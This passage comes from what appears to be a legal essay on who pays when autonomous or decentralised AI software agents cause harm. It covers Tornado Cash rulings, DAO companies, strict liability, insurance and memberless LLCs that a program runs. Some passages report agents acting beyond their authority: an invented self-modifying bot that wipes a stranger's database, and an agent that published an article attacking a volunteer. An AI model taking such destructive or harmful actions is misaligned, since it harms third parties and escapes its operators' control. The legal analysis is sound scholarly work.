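The strongest authority for the view that decentralised code is beyond the law's reach comes from a dispute over US sanctions on Tornado Cash. This set of programs on Ethereum hides where cryptocurrency came from by pooling people's deposits and paying them out to new addresses. The US Treasury imposed the sanctions in August 2022, alleging that people had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen.

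Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash sued the Treasury for sanctioning it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court agreed that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreign "property", and the judges held that the mixer's core programs weren't property because nobody could own them, change them or keep anyone else from using them. More than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in the procedure that permanently gave up the power to change them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a district judge permanently barred it from enforcing them.

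The ruling concerned what the Treasury could block and did not decide who is liable for harm. The judges also distinguished programs that no one can change from those that someone can still update. People voted for each of the 300 changes to the bot in the invented case, so the volunteers could hardly argue that no one can alter it.

Legal action against the people who built Tornado Cash has been more successful than action against the programs. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could seek another trial. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors had focused on the money the founders made and on what they still controlled, including the website most customers used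 to reach the programs.

A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in May 2024 for laundering about $1.2 billion. Pertsev argued that the programs ran by themselves. The judges answered that the programs did so because he and the other developers had designed them that way. He appealed.

Two weeks after the Storm verdict, a senior US Justice Department official said the department would not approve new charges of unlicensed money transmission against developers whose software was truly decentralised and gave them no control over users' assets. The policy protects only developers who have really given up control, and it does not affect civil claims.

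### Forming a company for the DAO

Members of a DAO can avoid the partnership problem by registering the DAO as a company. A 2021 Wyoming law lets a DAO become a limited liability company, a legal person that can own property and be sued. Its members do not have to pay its debts merely because they are members. In return, the DAO must say in its name that it is a DAO, publish a way to identify the programs that manage it, and keep a representative in Wyoming who can receive legal papers. As passed, the law let programs manage the company only if people could still update them, which would have ruled out code like the core of Tornado Cash.

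A second Wyoming law, in force since July 2024, covers nonprofit groups with at least 100 members. These groups can run a business and pay people reasonable amounts for their work, but they can't distribute profits to members. This form suits large online communities better because it doesn't require them to register every member. The fifty volunteers in variant C would be too few to qualify unless the voters also joined.

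Neither law protects members from liability for their own carelessness. A volunteer who gave the bot the password to the firm's database could still be personally liable. A court may also hold members personally liable if they have treated the company's money as their own. But a member who only voted, or only supplied a machine, would normally not be liable, and the firm would have a claim against the company for whatever was in the wallet.

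### A program whose maker has let it go

Suppose instead that one person launches the bot, destroys every key and abandons it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers who should own such a program, using the example of a newsletter that a program compiles, sells and distributes. If everyone lost the record of who owned it, the newsletter would keep coming out and subscribers would keep paying.

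Some owners might deliberately lose the record of their ownership. Fagan discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's question of why anyone would own an AI system and pay tax on its earnings if they could renounce it and still enjoy its services. A tax-filing program with no known owner could undercut a company that pays tax, which would give more owners a reason to disappear.

Fagan would solve this with old rules of property law:

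- If someone can trace the program to its creator, the creator owns it, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf.
- If no one can trace it but it sits on a server that only one person uses, that person owns it.
- If it sits on a large cloud provider's servers, it belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it.
- If it is harmful or worthless, so that nobody wants it, the government or a charity could pay a bounty for its capture.

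These rules would give abandoned programs a responsible owner from then on, which is useful if the program is worth having. They do less for people the program has already harmed. A new owner isn't usually liable for earlier damage, and if new owners were, nobody would want to take over a bot that had just wiped a $400,000 database. The rules also fit variant C badly, because the bot is on fifty people's private machines and a bounty for decrypted access might encourage hackers to attack them.

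Who owns an agent matters less for liability than who released it. Negligence depends on what a person did, and giving up ownership afterwards doesn't undo a careless act. Someone who leaves a car on a hill with the handbrake off is still liable if they give up ownership while it is rolling. Robert Morris, a student, was convicted over a self-copying program even though he had lost control of it. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the program, but it had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

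Launching a program with no means of stopping it may be careless. A kill switch is easy to build, so under the Hand formula its absence is hard to excuse. Advocates of such programs would reply that the real burden is losing the program's independence, which was the point of building it. That argument has some force for a payment system that people use to avoid a corrupt government, but very little for a hobby bot that merges untested code.

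The person who launched the program may also be easier to find than they expect. Someone had to put the first coins in the program's wallet, and the blockchain keeps a permanent public record of that payment. If the coins came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court order to the exchange may reveal the customer's name.

### Orders to hosts, and defendants in other countries

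Even if nobody can pay, the firm may want the bot stopped before it overwrites another database. A court can order a volunteer who is a defendant to switch off their machine. American federal courts can also bind outsiders who know of an order and are in "active concert or participation" with a defendant, but it is doubtful whether this covers a host that only supplies a server.

Judges have acted against programs that ran on many machines. In 2011 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Rustock, a network of about a million hijacked computers that sent spam. A federal court let the company seize the network's control servers from five hosting companies in seven American cities, and the spam stopped. A program with no control servers is harder to stop this way because the court would have to reach nearly every machine. One developer also told Hu and colleagues that it is "technically very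 difficult" to prove that a software agent won't start up again.

English courts have broad powers to order innocent intermediaries to help stop a wrong. In *Cartier v British Telecommunications* (2018), which concerned websites selling counterfeit watches, the Supreme Court held that the companies requesting the blocking of websites should normally pay for it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets national courts order hosts to end an infringement.

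Making a host pay damages is harder. Under the same Act, hosts are generally not liable for unlawful material or activity they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they do. American law protects websites and hosts from most liability for what other people post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court even refused to enforce an order that would have made Yelp remove a user's defamatory reviews. The victim of a defamatory software agent would have the same problem. The protection less clearly covers a host whose machine sends a command that destroys a stranger's data.

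The volunteers are in a weaker legal position than a commercial host. A cloud company has millions of customers and doesn't choose their programs, whereas each volunteer chose to run this bot and could have read about how it merged changes. If a sealed processor hid what the bot was doing, a volunteer could argue that they didn't know, but they had also agreed to run something they couldn't check.

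The volunteers may live in a dozen countries. Courts in the firm's own country will often hear the claim because the damage happened there, and in the EU they will usually apply that country's law for the same reason. Collecting the money is harder because a court abroad must first recognise the judgment, and it may refuse if the volunteer had no connection with the country whose court issued it.

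The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the EU and the United Kingdom have joined, makes it easier for members to recognize each other's judgments. But its rule for damage to property covers only tangible property, and only when the defendant acted in the country that gave the judgment. A firm that lost data because of a machine on another continent may not meet either condition.

A court may be able to reach an agent's wallet more easily than the people behind it. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid hackers about $950,000 in bitcoin to unlock a customer's computers. Investigators traced 96 of the bitcoins to an exchange, and the English High Court froze them without knowing who the hackers were. This works when the coins reach a company that obeys court orders. While they stay in a wallet whose only key is inside a sealed processor, there is nobody the court can order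 to freeze them.

### What the firm can claim from fifty volunteers

Hu and colleagues argue that existing law falls short for decentralised agents because these programs operate across borders and resist outside control, punishing the people who launched one may not stop it, and the program itself is not a legal person. All of this applies to the most extreme design, in which an anonymous launcher has vanished, nobody votes, the AI model is free to download, and the hosts are interchangeable strangers who can't see what they are running. The firm would probably recover nothing from such a program.

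Variant C is much less extreme, because its volunteers know what they are running and share the cost. The firm's best chance is to show that the volunteers were partners, which may depend on where the wallet's money came from. If customers paid the bot for its work and the volunteers hoped to earn something, they were arguably running a business together. If the money came from donations and only covered electricity, they were sharing a hobby, not a business. In California, members of a nonprofit association aren't liable for its debts merely for belonging to it, so the firm would have to prove a separate case against each volunteer.

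Separate claims against the volunteers would be weak, because each could say that switching off one machine would have left forty-nine running, so their own carelessness made no difference. Even the volunteer whose machine sent the fatal command could say that the bot would otherwise have used a different one. These excuses fail in a partnership, where the question is whether a partner failed to take reasonable care while acting in the course of the business. Human review would have cost each volunteer only $100 a year, and the partners would find it hard to explain why none of them suggested it.

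If the volunteers were partners, the firm could recover more than in the original case, where the hobbyist's $60,000 leaves $340,000 unpaid. Fifty volunteers with the same assets would have $3 million between them. If the wallet held $50,000, the firm would usually have to take that first, and could then demand the other $350,000 from any partner. If all fifty shared this equally, each would lose $7,000. If the firm could reach only ten partners, each of those ten would lose $35,000.

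Decentralisation therefore tends to spread liability among the people who run a program for profit, and removes it only when they have really given up both control and profit. The rule is hard on small participants. Under the test in *Samuels*, a volunteer who lent an old computer and never voted might escape liability, because they had no real say in the business. A volunteer who voted regularly, owned a house and lived in the same country as the firm would be the obvious person to sue, even if they had voted against the fatal change.

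The volunteers could have avoided most of this risk by forming a Wyoming company, which costs about $100 to register. The firm would then have had a clear defendant with an address for legal papers, but it would very likely have been able to collect only the $50,000 in the wallet.

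## Liability without fault, compulsory insurance and the operator who cannot pay

If everyone behind a software agent took reasonable care, its victim usually has no negligence claim. Strict liability would fill that gap, but it wouldn't give the defendant any more money. The small firm in the invented case could win under a strict rule and still collect only the hobbyist's $60,000, so anyone who proposes strict liability also has to explain where the money will come from.

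### When everyone was careful

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The invented bot, for example, has an expected loss of $2,000 a year even with human review. If a hobbyist pays for that review, the bot's victims bear the remaining loss under a negligence rule, while the hobbyist bears it under strict liability.

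Suppose for now that the hobbyist is rich enough to pay any claim. Both rules then give the hobbyist a reason to buy the $5,000 review, because it cuts the expected loss by $6,000. But running the bot carefully costs the hobbyist $5,000 a year under negligence and $7,000 under strict liability. If the bot is worth $6,000 a year to the hobbyist and nothing to anyone else, it does more harm than good, but only strict liability gives the hobbyist a reason to switch it off. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out this general argument in 1980.

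Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would be fair because it would shift risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues. This is a good reason to apply it to an AI company, but it is weaker for a hobbyist who earns nothing.

Negligence can also be the better rule. If strangers get $3,000 a year of benefit from the bot's free code, the bot is worth $9,000 in total and people are better off with it running. Under strict liability the hobbyist would still switch it off, because they would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Strict liability can also make victims less careful. A firm that expects full compensation has less reason to keep a backup, though a court can reduce its damages if it was careless.

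### Reservoirs, elephants and explosives

Judges have imposed liability without fault for a long time, and lawyers have looked to their rules as models for AI.

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped. The rule would not cover harm to a customer database by a program that escapes from someone else's server, although the situation seems similar. English judges have since confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) the House of Lords confirmed that it protects only rights in land. Australia's highest court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

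Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and a program can't commit a legal wrong. Neither can an animal, but its keeper may still be liable for the harm it does, so the law on animals is a better model in this respect. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus was liable because the law treats elephants as a dangerous species.

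Keepers of domestic animals have traditionally been strictly liable only if they knew that their particular animal was unusually dangerous. Americans call this the "one free bite" rule, although many states have replaced it with strict liability for dog bites. If a court applied the rule to the invented bot, it would ask whether the hobbyist knew that the bot had damaged data before. The first firm whose database the bot damaged would therefore lose its claim. Operators would also have a reason not to read their logs, because learning of earlier damage could make them liable for later damage.

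The rule for wild animals avoids that problem but requires deciding whether a whole species is dangerous, and a bot that rewrites itself may not stay the same kind of program for long. Classifying programs by what they can access would be more sensible. A program that can write to strangers' databases is dangerous mostly because of that access, even if its code changes.

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The bot threatens data more than bodies or buildings. Driving kills many more people than blasting, but it is too common to qualify. Software agents are becoming more common, which weakens the argument for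 treating them as abnormally dangerous even if they are no safer.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. An appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. The judges saw no reason to doubt that careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so they considered negligence law sufficient. The hobbyist's lawyer would argue that negligence law is also sufficient for a bot that merges untested code, since review would prevent three out of four losses.

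### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents, and Weil's punitive damages

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they used a program instead of a person. Many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended, so a company might escape them by giving a job to a program, which has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with objective standards. A court could treat a program as if it had intended the ordinary consequences of its acts, or ask whether the people who designed and deployed it had acted reasonably.

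This isn't necessarily strict liability, since a company that behaved reasonably may have a defence. It would change little for the firm in the invented case, because negligence already uses an objective standard. It would matter more for someone like Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom a software agent attacked in an article. Some defamation claims depend on whether the defendant knew a statement was false, and perhaps no person knew what the article said before it appeared.

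In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI models as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. This is easier to defend than treating every software agent as abnormally dangerous, because few companies train such models and nobody has shown that reasonable care makes them safe.

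Weil is mainly concerned about harm too large for any company to pay for. A developer has little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, and there may be no working courts afterwards. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases where the same kind of failure might have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, which its developer can pay for, and a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, for which the developer would pay almost nothing. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the developer take that loss into account, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because it happens only 1% of the time.

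That is 100 times the victim's actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. The 0.001% figure is an even harder problem, because experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by factors of a thousand or more, and the award would rise or fall in proportion.

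Weil also thinks present law has serious gaps, and warns that a program might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, while "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That is plausible for hacking, which requires intent, but a careless developer or operator might still be liable for negligence.

### Two proposals from 2026

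On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she presented it as a way to hold AI developers accountable for harm their software agents cause. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue them.

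The firm in the invented case is such a third party, with no contract or other connection with the model company. Under a law like this, it would not have to show what a careful developer would have done, but it would still have to show whose software agent the bot was. The model company supplied the model, volunteers wrote the program around it, and the bot rewrote that program 300 times. If the volunteers count as developers, the law would most burden people who gave their work away. A discussion draft invites comments on points like this before anyone introduces the bill.

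The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, written by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It would declare the development, training and release of the most powerful AI models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide whether the old test fits. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

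- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

The deaths and injuries could come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, though a legislature could choose a different figure. It exempts hosts, ordinary users, and independent businesses that deploy such a model or build it into a product. They could all still be liable under other laws.

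A developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It could still argue that the model didn't cause the harm, or that the developer's own contribution was too remote. If several large developers had worked on a model, the victim could recover full damages from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

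The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in its summary of the proposal that strict liability would give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". However, the incentive would be weak for smaller losses. The firm's $400,000 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. A single model would have to wipe about 2,500 such databases in a year to reach it, assuming that lost data counts as property damage. The hobbyist would be exempt in any case because they only deployed the model.

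### The case for existing law

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who formerly led the White House's AI work, both consider it more effective than new rules. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

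There is a good argument for this position. A regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, and may write rules for models that are out of date within a year, whereas a court sees what went wrong and can ask whether the defendant should have prevented it. Relying on courts also lets companies release harmless products without asking permission. Existing law is available now, while Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that federal AI legislation is moving slowly. Even Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, told senators that the common law was "flexible and adaptable", according to Roll Call.

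But Bessent's own description goes beyond existing law. Stanciuc quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, whereas today the victim of a software agent usually has to prove that its creators were careless or that their product was defective. Eastland also found legal experts who doubted that current law was strong enough, and reported that few precedents establish who must pay or how careful developers have to be. Until there are more, a company can't easily tell which precautions the law requires.

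The administration has also wanted to limit liability. According to The Fulcrum, a federal policy framework for AI recommended that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* objects that the framework would also ban state AI laws. The Fulcrum reports exceptions for state laws that protect children, consumers and public safety, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive. It is less clear whether a rule written specifically for AI, such as California's ban on defendants blaming an AI system's autonomy, would survive.

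The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September don't help victims get compensation. Roll Call reported that Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a third party whose database is deleted by an agent can't enforce a moral obligation in court.

Opponents of strict liability point out that it makes careful companies pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. A large company can add the cost to its prices or insure against it. A small competitor may be unable to do either, so a strict rule could leave the market to a few large companies. It might also slow the replacement of people by safer software. An employer may owe nothing when a careful clerk accidentally wipes a database, but under a strict rule for programs it would have to pay when a program did the same, even if the program did so half as often.

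Open-source authors have a stronger objection to strict liability because they can't charge more to cover the risk, refuse dangerous customers or recall their work. Making the original volunteers strictly liable for every copy of the invented bot would give them a strong reason to stop publishing. It would do little for safety, since they have no access to the servers where people run the copies.

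The Future of Life Institute's bill mostly avoids this by covering only very large developers. But a large developer that let anyone download its model would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, even if a stranger had altered the model. Critics could reasonably say that this discourages companies from sharing models that researchers and small businesses need. Supporters could answer that a company that cannot recall a model should be more careful about releasing it. That answer is convincing for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but not for every free program.

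### What the hobbyist has to lose

Strict liability gives people a reason to be careful only if they can pay. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for someone who has too little money to cover the damage. Shavell analysed how this affects the incentive to be careful in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

In the invented case, the firm loses $400,000, but the hobbyist can't lose more than $60,000. Human review cuts the yearly chance of the loss by 1.5 percentage points, which saves the hobbyist an average of $900 a year (1.5% of $60,000). A hobbyist who cares only about money will not spend $5,000 on it. Under strict liability, the hobbyist would need about $333,000 in assets before review was worth buying.

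If operators don't have to insure, a negligence rule works slightly better here than strict liability because it can lead them to take more care. A hobbyist who reviews the merges owes nothing even if the database is lost, so review saves the full 2% of $60,000, or $1,200. An operator with $300,000 would pay for review under negligence but not under strict liability.

The table compares what the hobbyist would pay on average each year, excluding the $5,000 for review. Premiums equal the insurer's expected payments, with nothing added for costs or profit.

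| Rule and insurance | Without review | With review | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no insurance | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Strict liability, no insurance | $1,200 | $300 | $900 |
| Strict liability, $100,000 of cover | $3,200 | $800 | $2,400 |
| Strict liability, $400,000 of cover | $8,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Paying $5,000 for review is worthwhile only with full insurance. With $100,000 of cover, the hobbyist's own $60,000 is also at risk, but the combined $160,000 is still too little to justify the review.

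The incentive may be even weaker than the table suggests. American bankruptcy law lets people escape most debts for accidents they caused carelessly, and state law often protects some of their property. A business can also deliberately arrange its assets so that victims can't collect. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi ran over a pedestrian. The fleet's owner had divided it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. The operator in variant B could likewise put each of its bots in a separate company with no assets to seize.

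### Compulsory insurance

Full insurance works because the hobbyist pays for the risk in advance. The premium would be $8,000 a year without review and $2,000 with it, so buying review would save $1,000 overall. An insurer might also require a free precaution, such as a read-only password, that would cut the yearly chance of the loss to 0.4% and the premium to $1,600.

This depends on the insurer being able to check what the hobbyist does. Charging everyone the same premium would remove even the small incentive the hobbyist had before. An insurer can inspect a password setting fairly easily, but would find it much harder to estimate the risk of a program that changes with every merge. A sensible policy might therefore require the operator to test each change and keep the results.

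The required cover would also have to be high enough to give operators a financial reason to take care. In the invented case, the hobbyist would have no such reason to pay for review if the minimum were below about $273,000. Legislators often choose much lower figures to keep insurance affordable. California, for example, requires drivers to carry only $15,000 of cover for damage to other people's property.

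In October 2020 the European Parliament called for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, with a limit of €1 million for property damage, and require them to carry insurance. The European Commission instead proposed a fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

**What insurers will cover.** A duty to insure would in practice be a ban if no insurer sold the policy, and some insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that insurers can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for some policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Even a policy with no AI exclusion might not help the firm,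 because standard American business liability policies have long excluded the loss of electronic data.

Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. If 10,000 reviewed bots fail independently, an insurer can expect about 50 claims a year and set its premiums to cover them. If a faulty update to one AI model made all 10,000 wipe a database on the same day, the claims would total $4 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

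Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI systems that underperform since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, launched similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up also launched in 2025, combines insurance for software agents with an audit against its own safety standard. These products suit a business with records that an auditor can examine, like the company in variant B. A hobbyist whose bot follows strangers' votes would have fewer records to show an underwriter.

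Lawmakers could require insurance only for programs that can spend other people's money or change their data. A hobbyist whose program only sorted photographs would not need a policy. Someone who couldn't insure a self-modifying bot with access to strangers' databases would have to give it less access or switch it off, which seems reasonable.

### Deposits and compensation funds

A deposit is simpler than insurance because the money is there before anything goes wrong. In California, companies that test driverless cars on public roads can use insurance, a bond or their own resources to prove that they could pay $5 million. With a bond, another company promises to pay the victim and can then demand the money back from the operator.

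A deposit does little to change the hobbyist's incentives. If the hobbyist posts the $60,000, the firm can collect it more easily, but the hobbyist has no more to lose than before. A $400,000 deposit would create the right incentive, but the hobbyist doesn't have that much, and a company that issues bonds would probably refuse someone who could never repay it. Deposits work best for companies that have the money and might otherwise move it out of reach.

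A compensation fund can pay when nobody can identify the operator. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates victims of uninsured and untraceable drivers. A similar fund could help people harmed by an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's, or by a decentralised agent whose volunteers a court can't find.

If the fund were the main source of compensation, careful operators would help pay for the harm careless ones cause. Suppose 10,000 people ran the invented bot and half of them paid for review. The fund would need $50 million a year, or $5,000 from each operator. A careful operator would pay $10,000 including review, and a careless one would pay $5,000. A fund is therefore better as a last resort after compulsory insurance, with the right to recover its money from anyone it later identifies. It would also have to find operators to collect the levy from,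 and those who hid best would not contribute.

### Making developers pay for their customers

The company that built the AI model can probably afford $400,000, so a legislature could make it pay. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that victims will go uncompensated if they can claim only against small, hostile actors with limited funds. It recommends strict liability for AI developers and some deployers, but only for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

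For ordinary losses, developer liability could make the hobbyist even less careful, because the hobbyist would lose nothing by skipping review if the model company paid for everything. In theory, the company could act as an insurer and charge the hobbyist an extra $8,000 a year without review or an extra $2,000 with it. But to the company, the hobbyist's requests are just one customer's among millions, so it would more likely raise everyone's prices or refuse to serve bots that merge their own code.

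The argument for developer liability is stronger when the developer can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a model company could train its model to request confirmation before overwriting data, that one change would protect the potential victims of every customer's agent. Halving the losses from 10,000 reviewed bots would save $10 million a year, which no individual hobbyist could achieve.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer first compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In the same way, an insurer could pay the small firm first and then argue with the model company about who should have taken the missing precaution.

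The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products, takes solvency into account more directly. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a company that deployed an AI system could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. This would spare small deployers some expensive lawsuits. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the victim could still sue the deployer, although a deployer like the hobbyist could pay only 15% of the firm's loss.

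Developers can be judgment-proof too. A company worth $60 billion that caused $400 billion of harm could pay only 15% of it, and would have the same weak incentive to spend money on prevention. American nuclear law deals with this by sharing the cost. Each large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute to a pool, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a reason to watch how carefully the others worked. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but would not require them to hold insurance or contribute to a pool.

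## Making the software agent itself liable

With insurance, deposits and compensation funds, the defendant is still a person or a company. Some lawyers have proposed letting the victim sue the program itself. The law would first have to make the program a legal person that can own money and lose it in a lawsuit.

Making a software agent liable would not imply that it is conscious or has moral rights. Companies aren't conscious, yet they own property and defend lawsuits. American shipping law lets a claimant sue a ship. In *The China* (1868), a pilot whom New York law had required a steamship to take aboard carelessly caused it to sink another vessel. The owners had done nothing wrong, but the Supreme Court held the ship liable, so a court could sell it to pay the claim. This worked because a steamship is worth a lot of money, whereas a bot on a rented server is usually worth nothing to a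 creditor.

### Trustees and electronic persons

In a 1992 article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that a program could not compensate anyone if it broke its duties. Solum answered that it could carry insurance. The article dealt separately with whether a program should have constitutional rights, and the law could allow a program to serve as a trustee without granting it those rights.

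In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one of several options, giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

In 2019, a group of experts advising the Commission saw no need for the new status because people or existing companies could nearly always answer for the harm. They reasoned that an electronic person would be useful to victims only if it had funds of its own, and that those funds would then cap what victims could collect. By October 2020 the European Parliament agreed. Its resolution calling for compulsory insurance also stated that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary.

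### A company with no members

In the United States, a program may not need a new legal status. Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, suggested that it could run a limited liability company (LLC) that has no members, as an LLC's owners are called. The company would be the legal person, and the program would make its decisions.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure:

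1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which the company will do whatever the program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the program needs.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can then sign contracts, buy a house and go to court, with no human in charge of it. Outsiders can still sue it, and the state can still regulate or dissolve it. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, or the company would lose every lawsuit by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

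Most of the argument is about the last step. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, notes that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and argues that a company with no members would therefore stop being an LLC. Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules allow for a period without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members.

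Many states follow a uniform statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years.

Scherer also expects judges to reject the arrangement as absurd. Bayern thinks they would hesitate, because the challenge would probably come after the company had made many ordinary deals with people who had done nothing wrong. If the company had bought a house eight months earlier, for example, a court would have to decide who gets the house and who gets the money.

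That is a good reason not to undo a sale, but it gives little protection to a founder whose program has wiped a stranger's database. A court could accept that the company exists and still hold the founder liable for setting it up carelessly.

If judges did insist on members, a founder could form two LLCs that own each other. The founder could also pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern and several co-authors, examines German, Swiss and British company law for similar possibilities.

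Only one state would have to accept the technique, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it. The question doesn't seem to have reached a court yet.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted Bayern's reading of the law and found it alarming. LoPucki defined an algorithmic entity as a company or other legal entity that no human controls. Such entities would do best at crime, LoPucki argued, because they have no bodies, are hard to catch and are "impossible to punish". A program could also use a company to hide that it is a program when it opens accounts or hires people.

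LoPucki doubts that governments could stop this. Most American states register a company without asking who controls it, and companies can easily move to a state or country with weaker rules. States also compete for registration fees, so a strict state would mostly lose business.

A court can dissolve a company or take its money, so "impossible to punish" is too strong. But registering a replacement company can cost as little as $100, and a program could do it in minutes. LoPucki's warning about secrecy is harder to answer. Bayern acknowledges that operating agreements are private and that a promoter could name a false member, so a victim might never learn that a program was in charge.

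### Which program did it?

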